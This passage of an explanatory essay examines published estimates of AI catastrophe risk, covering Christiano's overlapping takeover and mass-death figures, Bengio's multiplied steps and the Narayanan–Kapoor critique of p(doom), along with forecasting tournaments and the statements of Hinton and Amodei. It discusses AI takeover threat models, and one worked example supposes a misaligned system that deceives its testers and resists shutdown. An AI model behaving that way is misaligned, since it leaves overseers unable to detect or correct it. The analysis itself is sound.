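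### Three outcomes that overlap

People often asked Christiano how likely a really bad outcome from AI was. He answered in April 2023 in a short post, *My views on "doom"*, where he pointed out that the question has many versions with different answers. In particular, AI could ruin the future without killing everyone. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces his three main figures and the smaller ones that make them up:

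- He gave AI takeover a 22% chance. This consists of a 15% chance that humans build AI systems that take over, and a 7% chance that those systems don't but go on to build smarter ones, and a takeover follows later.
- He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the building of powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labor obsolete. By "most" he meant more than half. An AI takeover accounts for 11 points of this, and other causes, such as more destructive wars or terrorism, for 9.
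- He gave a 46% chance that humanity has "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years. This includes the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without one, and 15% for everything else, such as a permanent dystopia or people driving themselves crazy.

Christiano's estimates of 22%, 20% and 46% cover overlapping outcomes, so adding them counts some outcomes more than once. The sum is 88%, nearly twice the 46% he gave for all these outcomes together.

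| What happens | Chance | Part of the 22% (takeover) | Part of the 20% (most die) | Part of the 46% (future ruined) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and most humans die | 11% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI takes over and most humans survive | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Most humans die without a takeover | 9% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way | 15% | No | No | Yes |
| None of these | 54% | No | No | No |

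Adding the three main figures counts the first row three times and the next two rows twice. The rows don't overlap, so you can add them, and the first four total 46%.

Christiano didn't state the 11% in the second row, which is the 22% chance of a takeover minus the chance of one that kills most people. He thought many people might survive a takeover because the AI systems in charge could care about humans a little, which might be enough. One reader noticed that the estimate for deaths had a ten-year limit but the estimate for takeovers had none, so some of the survivors in that row might die later. Christiano replied that almost all of the takeover risk fell within the ten years, and that his views weren't precise enough to separate the two.

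The 54% in the last row includes bad futures as well as good ones. A commenter on the graphical version imagined an immortal dictator who rules the world for a thousand years and then loses power. That would be terrible, but humanity could eventually recover from it, so it wouldn't count towards the 46%.

### "0.5 significant figures"

Christiano called the numbers best guesses and joked that they had "0.5 significant figures", meaning that even the first digit was uncertain. He said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new. The second and third answers are double and half the odds of the first. One commenter suggested that he report his average answer and its usual range, which would have told readers the same thing more directly.

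Only the 15% for takeover by AI systems that humans build had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend that anyone defer even to that number. On the rest, he called himself "just a person who's thought about it a bit in passing". He later said he wrote the post mainly because people had misunderstood some numbers he gave on a podcast.

On that podcast, Bankless, he had given "up to a 50-50 chance of doom" soon after human-level AI and a 10 to 20% chance of a takeover with most humans dead. Fortune (2023) quoted both. Six days after his clarification, Cuthbertson's *ChatGPT creator says there’s 50% chance AI ends in ‘doom’* (2023) used only the first figure in its headline, while Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* used the takeover estimate.

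Unlike Pichai, Christiano made clear that his figures already assume people will do their best to prevent a catastrophe. When a reader asked about the odds without that effort, he guessed that the chance of a takeover by systems that humans build would be about 50% instead of 15%. He was counting on people's efforts to remove about 70% of that risk. But he warned that "no effort" is hard to define. A company might fix a dangerous fault simply because customers want a product that works, and it isn't clear whether that counts as an effort to prevent a takeover.

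### Bengio multiplies steps

Yoshua Bengio reached his 2023 p(doom) by dividing one path to catastrophe into steps, whereas Christiano listed ways the future could turn out. Bengio told Australia's ABC News that July that he "got around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic". He started from a 50% chance that AI reaches human-level abilities within a decade. He then put the chance that AI systems, or people using them, would turn the technology against humanity on a large scale at more than 50%. He was still worried about AI systems themselves turning against humanity two years later, when Fortune (2025) reported his warning that companies could create machines with "preservation goals" of their own.

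The two steps don't produce his answer. Half of 50% is 25%, and since the second step was more likely than not, the product should be higher still. Bengio had other inputs, so the full calculation might look like this:

P(catastrophe) = P(human-level AI within a decade) × P(large-scale attack | human-level AI) × P(catastrophe | large-scale attack).

If an attack had a 50% chance of happening, it would need an 80% chance of succeeding to give a total of 20%. If it had a 60% chance of happening, it would need about a 67% chance of succeeding. This third factor is only a guess at his reasoning, but some further step must have lowered the total. Multiplying only the two published numbers would overestimate his p(doom) because an attack might fail.

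Leaving out a whole path has the opposite effect. Bengio's first step covers only the 50% chance that human-level AI arrives within ten years. If all of his 20% comes from that case, he must put the chance of catastrophe at 40% when AI does arrive by then. If human-level AI is certain to arrive eventually and will be just as dangerous when it does, his p(doom) with no deadline would be 40%, twice the number he gave.

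Christiano adds probabilities where Bengio multiplies them, so his method has almost the reverse problem. His total would be too low if he forgot an outcome, and too high if two outcomes overlapped without his noticing. His category for "some other way" of ruining the future protects him from forgetting an outcome, but it is hard to estimate the chance of things you haven't thought of.

### When steps depend on each other

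Multiplying the chances of successive steps can also give a badly wrong answer when people treat the steps as independent. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. With a 50% chance at each stage, Trump had about a 2% chance of surviving all six. He won the nomination the next year. A candidate who has survived the first three stages has shown that he is stronger than people thought, so his chance at the fourth should be higher than 50%.

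The same applies to AI safeguards. Suppose a catastrophe requires three failures: developers don't align a system, their tests don't reveal this, and they can't shut it down. Each failure has a 50% chance when considered alone. If they were independent, the chance of all three would be

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%.

But a system that developers have failed to align may also try to deceive its testers and resist being shut down. Suppose that tests miss 80% of misaligned systems, and that developers fail to shut down 90% of the misaligned systems that pass the tests. The chance of all three failures is then

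0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 36%.

Each failure can still have a 50% chance overall, because the tests and the off switch may work much better on aligned systems. The second answer is nearly three times the first only because it allows for a common cause. Dependence between failures can also lower the total, for example if an early failure frightens governments into acting before the next one.

To avoid the mistake, you have to estimate the probability of each step assuming that all the earlier ones have happened. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who thinks the many controversial steps on the way to doom are a reason for skepticism, says he does this. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* agrees that he isn't making the most obvious errors, but argues that other people's failures with this method should have made him more cautious. The method is hard to use well because, to estimate the last step,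 you have to imagine a world in which every earlier safeguard has failed and ask what those failures would have taught you about the problem.

Small doubts add up over many steps, so ten steps with a 90% chance each have only a 35% chance of all happening. A skeptic can get a low p(doom) by dividing the path to catastrophe into enough steps, and a pessimist can get a high one by doing the same to the path to survival.

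### The footnote of September 2026

Christiano joined OpenAI's board on September 9, 2026, during the uproar over Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quoted his warning that if we build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects us to lose control of it permanently, and "most people could die". The warning is conditional and includes no probability. Other reports, including Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, quoted his view that there was a "meaningful risk" of losing control in the very near term. Readers of these passages could easily conclude that he had stopped giving numbers.

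In a footnote to his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that if he had to quantify the "meaningful risk" he describes, he would put it at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He added almost the same caveat as in 2023, that these figures expressed his subjective beliefs and were "not a claim to have a model that produces precise or stable estimates". Inc. Russia reported both figures in November.

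Christiano used "meaningful" to mean 4% or 15%, depending on the deadline. The two figures also show that he expected the danger to grow. A steady risk of 4% a year would come to about 11.5% over three years, so his 15% implies a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years.

In 2023 he had put the total chance of an AI takeover at 22%. If he means roughly the same thing by "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", then by 2026 he thought the total was higher or expected most of the risk to fall within three years, and quite possibly both. He wrote that he "now" believed the risk was meaningful because AI was improving so fast and alignment remained so hard.

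Christiano gave more numbers that November. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes two from a lecture in Toronto. Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) gives a third in its introduction to a podcast interview, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports a fourth.

| Source | Outcome | Deadline | Condition | Probability |
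|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, September | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | One year | None | 4% |
| Christiano, September | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | Three years | None | 15% |
| Constantin, November | AI takeover | Next year | None stated | About 10% |
| Wilkins, November | Misaligned AI makes normal life impossible | One year | None stated | "Maybe 20 percent" |
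| Patel, November | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One year | Nobody slows down | 1 in 3 |
| Wilkins, November | AI takeover | None stated | Developers build AI as fast as they can | About 50% |

The November figures range from 10 to 50%, but they don't contradict each other because they cover different outcomes. AI could make normal life impossible without taking over, and a system able to overthrow the government might not try. The 50% also assumes a reckless race. Wilkins begins his article by calling a coin toss perhaps the best odds we get of averting a takeover "over the next year or so", which drops the assumption of a reckless race and adds a deadline. *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, Antena 3's Romanian report on the same lecture, quotes Christiano as seeing a "high risk" of a takeover within three years, so anyone who read only that report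 would think he hadn't given a number.

Christiano's figure rose from 4% in September 2026 to about 10% in November, an increase in odds by a factor of about 2.7. By his own account, he could have moved this far without any new evidence, because he said in 2023 that he might give answers from 33 to 66% on different days, and those differ by a factor of about four in odds. He may still have seen new evidence that autumn, and the two figures may not be for exactly the same event or period.

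### What the board seat explains

Christiano's new position gives him reasons to be careful. He sits on the committee that has the final say over whether OpenAI releases a new model, according to Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*. He still advises the US government, where he recuses himself from matters involving OpenAI. A high number from him could affect the company, and critics could accuse him of hypocrisy for staying. Wilkins already does, arguing that his presence on the board undermines his warnings.

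This may be why he put the figures in a footnote, said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and spoke to Patel as a private citizen. But it didn't stop him from giving two numbers on the day he joined and higher ones two months later. Constantin also quotes him as saying that AI companies "should stop that right now" about their work on better algorithms, which doesn't sound like agreed company wording.

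Christiano wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to "an acceptable level", but he didn't say what level he would accept. The board seat would give him a motive for leaving that out. Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter" is one such limit. Two committee members who both put the risk over the next year at 4% should vote very differently if one would accept 5% and the other only 0.1%. Knowing Christiano's limit would help outsiders judge his votes more than another estimate of the risk would.

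### A refusal or a better answer?

Under a strict definition, Christiano refused to give a p(doom) in 2023, and that reading has some merit. An interviewer who asks for one figure and gets three can't tell which the speaker considers most important. A less honest speaker could stress the 20% to investors and the 46% to campaigners without saying anything false. Splitting a guess into parts can also make it look more scientific than it is. Christiano gave figures like 22% and 46% but warned readers that he couldn't vouch for the first digit.

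But the separate figures corrected misunderstandings that a single figure had caused. In March 2023, Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* had listed Christiano at 10 to 20%, well below several other worried researchers. After reading Christiano's post, one commenter who put the chance of humanity irreversibly ruining its future at 80 to 90% wrote that the two of them were closer than he had thought, because he had assumed Christiano's number was nearer 20% than 50%.

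Separate figures also show what kind of disaster a person expects. In 2025 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, put his p(doom) at about 12% and the chance of extinction by 2050 at no less than 9%. Extinction within 25 years makes up at least three-quarters of his p(doom). For Christiano, the deaths of most humans within ten years of powerful AI make up 20 of 46 points, or about 43%. The two men used somewhat different definitions and deadlines, but Christiano's much higher total included a larger share of futures in which most people survive the disaster.

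The breakdown also let readers discuss which risks deserve more attention, which they could not have done with only the 46% figure. One reader was surprised that Christiano thought humanity "going crazy" was about as likely as an AI takeover, and wondered whether it deserved more attention because so few people work on it. The reply was that it would probably be harder to influence, because it would happen later, when people had huge amounts of superhuman AI labor to help them.

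Separate odds for separate outcomes are a better answer than a single number when listeners can work out the total for themselves, as they could from Christiano's post. Anyone who takes "doom" to mean that most people die can use his 20%, and anyone who includes every irreversible disaster can use his 46%. Listeners only have to choose a definition, which the question never gave. Someone who gave odds for only some of the steps, and no total, would be much closer to refusing to answer.

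## Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor: no valid method for a number

Christiano put the chance of losing control of AI within a year at 4%, but added that he had no model that could produce a precise or stable figure. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would tell governments to disregard such a number. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that nobody has a valid method for estimating the chance that AI wipes out humanity, and that a number without a method misleads the people who receive it. They reissued the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in autumn 2026 because p(doom) was influencing public debate more than ever. In a new introduction, they wrote that the latest estimates were no more rigorous than those of 2024.

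Hassabis complains that a single figure looks too exact, but Narayanan and Kapoor object to any estimate made without a valid method, even a range. They ask readers to imagine the two of them announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. Nobody would believe this without evidence, and changing it to "between 60 and 95%" wouldn't make it more believable.

### What a government owes its citizens

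A government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a rule against releasing AI models openly, for anyone to download and modify. The people and companies who benefit from open models would lose them because of a speculative future danger. If the only basis for the rule were a forecaster's 10% estimate of that danger, an official couldn't tell them why the figure wasn't 0.01%.

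Officials might well act on such a figure. IDM notes that many risk management frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable, which would normally make countermeasures compulsory. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to ignore numbers produced simply by surveying researchers and combining their answers.

The premise is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out strict regulation. Officials can justify a rule with reasons instead of a probability, for example by pointing to the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor call the 2023 statement on extinction risk "admirably blunt" for doing without numbers, though they strongly disagree with it. A government that leaves AI companies alone also exposes people to a danger they never agreed to, and those people could reasonably demand a justification too. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who is similarly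 skeptical of AI forecasts, points out in *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026) that the people who carry most of the risk don't make the decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim in several ways. They think putting numbers on forecasts is generally good, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel on AI and considers the panel extremely valuable. They don't object to extinction forecasts as academic work, and they accept that such forecasts may help companies. They also don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone.

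They would also like more forecasts of AI milestones, such as effects on jobs, as long as the questions are clear. In 2024, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little, because the question defined intelligence by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

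The panel that Narayanan advises faced a similar problem in 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

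### Past cases, theory and judgment

A forecaster can try to convince a skeptic by appealing to past cases, to a theory of how the event would happen, or to their own judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these works for extinction by AI.

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of a reference class, a group of similar drivers. Choosing the class takes some judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that different choices might change the estimate by about 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Choosing a class for political events is harder. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many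 people. A forecaster can't use any of these to determine whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. In one story, Sherlock Holmes can put his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids almost as methodically. They have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can calculate how often large ones should happen. They can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and destroy the world's agriculture.

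No comparable theory exists for AI. Some researchers predict how much computing power AGI will need by assuming that it must do about as many calculations as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far shakier than anything in the asteroid estimate, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control. Others have tried to calculate the risk itself, which lets readers check the arithmetic but still requires somebody to supply the probabilities. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, estimated the probability of a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, but stressed that some of the probabilities involved were uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

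Malcolm Sharpe, a reader, raised another difficulty in the comments on AI Snake Oil, as the newsletter was then called. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids by assuming that nobody acts to prevent it. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies try to make it controllable anyway because customers want products that follow instructions. Sharpe concluded that there is no "do nothing" case to compare a policy with, so probabilities are useless here. Christiano ran into the same difficulty when a reader asked him about the odds without any safety effort. But a government choosing between two rules can compare them with each other, so it doesn't always need a "do nothing" case.

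That leaves judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". In their view, a forecaster who relies on judgment still needs past cases or a theory, but asks for trust instead of explaining the forecast. The obvious way to earn that trust is a record of accurate forecasts.

### A gap of more than a hundred times

The best forecasting exercise that Narayanan and Kapoor could find was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. It had 169 participants, according to *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026). They included AI experts, specialists in other dangers and 89 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. Over several months they made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade each other, with money on offer for succeeding.

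| Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The AI experts' 75th percentile estimate is at least a hundred times the superforecasters' 25th, and few participants changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor also examined the participants' reasons and found no quantitative models, only the kind of speculation anyone might offer. For example, participants suggested that AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, that it might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, or that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

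The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the concerned group, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The skeptical group, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

Véliz concludes from such gaps that "we are clueless" and that we learn little about the world from the predictions. But she thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than the AI experts. Narayanan and Kapoor would also trust the superforecasters more, if they had to trust anyone, because past research found that training in forecasting matters more than knowledge of a subject. All three writers can therefore rank the estimates, which means they are not completely clueless.

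However, they may have ranked them wrongly. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an online reference page, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems later achieved on four tests of ability, while the experts gave 24.6%. Four tests are not many, and someone who underestimates the speed of progress may still be right about the danger. But if rapid progress makes a catastrophe more likely, as the institute's panel believes, the superforecasters' underestimate is a reason to think their figures for catastrophe were also too low.

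Narayanan and Kapoor discuss only reasons why p(doom) estimates may be too high, because they think people who want to restrict AI have to prove their case. One reason is that people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to work on it. Another is that a high p(doom) can show commitment to a cause.

The gap also matters less than it seems for some decisions. A member of the skeptical group commented on Astral Codex Ten that the group broadly agreed even a 0.1 to 1% risk was "frighteningly high".

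In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the general public. The two surveys differ in their participants and dates, but superforecasters seem to expect AI to do serious harm and doubt that the harm will grow large enough to end humanity.

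### Scoring forecasters on smaller events

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) responded to the essay by arguing that probabilities for rare or unique events are useful in general and can be useful for policy. She worked for Metaculus at the time and had co-written two of the Forecasting Research Institute's studies of AI risk. She also argued that forecasts make people accountable, because others can see who consistently predicts AI progress accurately.

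Forecasts of extinction can't provide that record, even if everyone survives. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that survival until 2100 would hardly show whether the people who said 3% or those who said 0.4% were right. The first group gave survival a 97% chance and the second gave it 99.6%. Someone who started out thinking the two groups equally likely to be right would end up only 50.7% confident in the second.

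Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasters' records on other questions can't help much either. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. The events' true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The other forecaster is better, but the difference hardly affects their overall scores. Under the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a forecast and what happened, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better score. Under the logarithmic score, another common rule, it would take about a hundred million. They conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates small risks.

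This is true of overall scores, but someone could examine the low forecasts separately. Suppose the cautious forecaster has given 1% to 2,000 events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1%. If the forecasts were right, about 20 of the events would happen, and there would be only about a 1% chance of seeing 10 or fewer. The actual number would be about 10, so a few thousand forecasts could expose the exaggeration. A larger exaggeration would take fewer forecasts to detect. If a forecaster gave 1% to 300 independent events, there would be only about a 5% chance that none of them would happen if the forecasts were right.

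But these events would have to be things like floods, coups and bank failures. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that skill at predicting one kind of event may not carry over to another, and that objection still applies. Someone who predicts elections well, for example, may not be good at predicting alien landings.

Smaller disasters involving AI are closer to the subject. Shendruk notes that the AI Incident Database has recorded over 1,600 cases of harm or near misses, though the data are very imprecise. But a fatal crash by a self-driving car has little in common with a takeover by superintelligence, whereas small and large asteroids obey the same physics. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that a trendline through deaths from AI would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but would describe today's technology rather than the future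 systems people are worried about.

A better approach is to look for events that the two camps expect to turn out differently. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters to find questions whose answers would be most informative about the risk, and came up with 75. Suppose that people worried about extinction give a 60% chance that a certain warning sign appears by 2030, and that skeptics give it 10%. An observer who was undecided between the camps should become about 86% confident in the worried camp if the sign appears, and about 31% confident if it doesn't. Either result would be far more informative than survival until 2100.

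This is the strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on track records, but the warning sign might show only that one camp understands AI better, not that its p(doom) is right. A person can correctly predict how AI systems behave in 2030 and still misjudge whether humanity can recover from the result.

### Asking AI systems for the forecast

In the Financial Times in September 2026, the economist Tim Harford described the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems forecast how likely AI is to cause various disasters. These range from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of the world's population, about a billion people. The systems gave the largest disaster a chance of less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%. Because "less than 5%" is only an upper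 limit, AI could account for anywhere from almost none of that total to more than half of it.

How far to trust these figures depends on which questions the systems answer well. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. But about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found them significantly worse at conditional questions, such as what would follow if one side won, and nobody yet knows how well they do on other unusual kinds of question. A forecast of catastrophe by 2050 depends on a long series of such conditions. The systems also learned from what people have written about AI, so they may partly be repeating human guesses. For now, Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to AI forecasts as much as to human ones.

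Harford sees an advantage in asking about smaller losses too, because people can observe them and may learn something about the larger risks. AI forecasters can also answer thousands of such questions cheaply, which would build a record much faster than a tournament can.

But Harford doubts that even an accurate number would be enough. He retells a story about a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but neglected to ask whether people would get it from mainframes or from smaller machines such as laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew p(doom) was 5% still wouldn't know whether to prepare for engineered viruses or for AI agents that escape control. Harford wonders whether exchanging p(doom)s is a good way to start serious conversations about AI or to avoid them.

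### Does a government need an estimate anyway?

A government that rejects every p(doom) still has to decide what to do about AI, and its decision implies something about the risk. Suppose a country of 340 million people would spend up to $10 million to save one life, and somebody proposes a safety rule that would cost $34 billion. On that scale, the death of everyone in the country would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. The rule would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than

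$34 billion ÷ $3.4 quadrillion = 0.001 percentage points.

So a government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the rule would reduce risk by less than that amount, whether or not anyone has done the calculation.

This shows that a government can't avoid the choice, but a guess doesn't become reliable because a decision depends on it. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such calculations because a large enough loss can make almost any precaution look worthwhile. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God even if the chance that he exists is tiny, because the reward is infinite. In the example, the right decision depends on whether the rule removes one chance in 10,000 or one in a million, which nobody knows.

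They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One example might be better protection of power stations against hackers. They also want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. Aryeh Englander, whose decision-threshold method is described above, asked in a comment on the essay how they could be confident of that when forecasts are so unreliable. He also asked why a policy should have to help if the risk is low but not if it is high.

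Their argument is weakest on these questions. Saying that something is "likely to increase" the risk is itself a forecast about extinction, even without a number. And a government that considers only policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible will make much the same choices as one that believes the risk is negligible.

Narayanan and Kapoor could defend this as a burden of proof. A jury can acquit a defendant without believing he is innocent, because courts treat convicting an innocent person as worse than freeing a guilty one. But that rule depends on which mistake is considered worse, so someone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility could argue that the burden of proof should fall on AI companies.

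### Probabilities without a model

Scott Alexander makes the general case for giving probabilities without a model in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. His best evidence is Samotsvety, a team of forecasters who estimate the probability of events such as a president's impeachment. Events to which they give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, and an oil trader who relied on their numbers would do better than one who guessed. Alexander sees no reason not to call such a number the chance of the event.

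Narayanan and Kapoor write that nothing is wrong in principle with assigning a probability to a unique event, and that better evidence could in theory make forecasts of extinction reliable one day. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian epistemology, the theory that beliefs come in degrees and should change with the evidence. The accusation misses their point, which is that a government shouldn't act on degrees of belief that nobody can explain or test, even though people can have them.

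Alexander also argues that a probability doesn't have to convey how much the speaker knows. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, and also for a biased coin when you don't know which side it favors. This is right for a single bet on the next toss. But if the biased coin lands on one side 90% of the time and the first toss is heads, the chance of heads on the next toss rises to 82%, while for the fair coin it stays at 50%. Somebody deciding whether to bet now or watch a few tosses first would need to know which coin it was. Officials deciding whether to regulate AI now or wait for more evidence are in a similar position, and they can't tell from a bare p(doom) how much they would learn by waiting.

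Alexander accepts that probabilities about AI are less secure than those about politics, but he thinks a number is still the best way to express a tentative opinion. He argues that someone who knew nothing at all should say 50%, and that people who find that absurd must know something, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world. But the 50% depends on how you divide the possible outcomes. If they are extinction and survival, an equal split gives extinction 50%, but if they are extinction, permanent rule by AI and human control, it gets only a third. He is right, though, that people have some relevant knowledge, and a number can summarize what they make of it.

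Numbers can also reveal a misunderstanding that words would hide. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. This bewildered experts, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite it as evidence that numbers communicate badly. But if Khan had only said she was optimistic, nobody would have known that she meant a 15% chance of doom.

### Hinton's 10%

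In September 2026, a BBC presenter asked Geoffrey Hinton about the estimate by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger. Hinton said that 10% seemed not unreasonable, but that nobody knew how to estimate the risk. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he explained that people have never before created beings that may soon be smarter than they are.

Hinton was once closer to refusing. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* reproduces an earlier interview in which he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity between "naught percent and 100 percent", laughed, and added only that it was not inconceivable. He later gave a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover, which he called a "wild guess" in an interview that Fortune reported. In September 2026 he gave the same range for catastrophic harm, calling it more of a gut feeling than a scientific estimate, according to NDTV Profit's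 *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*.

Hinton says openly that he has no method for estimating the risk, so he isn't presenting a feeling as a measurement. But he also said on the BBC that it would be "very foolish" to assume that the risk was as low as 1%. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put extinction by 2100 well below that. If nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, it is hard to see how he can dismiss the superforecasters' figure.

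Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked Hinton's figure in September. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor would agree with that, but Huang has also put the chance of AI destroying the world by 2030 at 0%. He has no better method for that number than Hinton has for his 10%, and he claims certainty, which Hinton never has.

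Hinton answered that he wasn't making a prediction, according to DoNews, a Chinese outlet that reported in October on his interview with the Guardian. He gives a number to convey that the risk is serious, even though nobody knows how serious. If someone told you that a car had a 10% chance of overturning, he said, you wouldn't get in. Most people wouldn't get in at 1% either, so his argument works just as well with that figure, which he called foolish.

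## Anthropic: what happened when its leaders and staff answered

Hinton left Google in 2023, so he can give a number without embarrassing an employer. Anthropic's chief executive and one of its senior researchers have both given numbers while working at the company, which makes the Claude models. Their experience is the best evidence of what Hassabis, Altman or Pichai might face if they answered.

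### Amodei's 25%

Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic in 2021 with other former OpenAI researchers who were worried about safety. At a summit in Washington in September 2025, Jim VandeHei, the head of Axios, asked for his p(doom). According to Axios' *Amodei on AI*, he replied, "I really hate that term", then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well".

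He gave a number even though he already disliked the language of doom and could have used that as a reason not to answer. Fortune (2025) reports that he had said on the Big Technology podcast that July, "I get very angry when people call me a doomer". In the same interview he connected his urgency about building beneficial AI with his father's death.

Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" could cover a permanent dictatorship or a war that most people survive, as well as extinction. Readers could easily mistake it for the chance of extinction alone, since Axios explained p(doom) in the same article as the probability that AI "destroys humanity". His two percentages add up to 100, which leaves no room for a mixed future, so he was probably dividing the possibilities roughly into good and bad. If mass death made up the same share of his bad outcomes as of Christiano's, about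 43%, his 25% would include roughly an 11% chance that most people die. Amodei hasn't given such a breakdown, and he didn't give a date.

Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, was on stage with him. Axios reports no answer from Clark, but VandeHei may have asked only Amodei.

### A resignation and a reply

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards self-improving AI. He said the people building AI earnestly believed that it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

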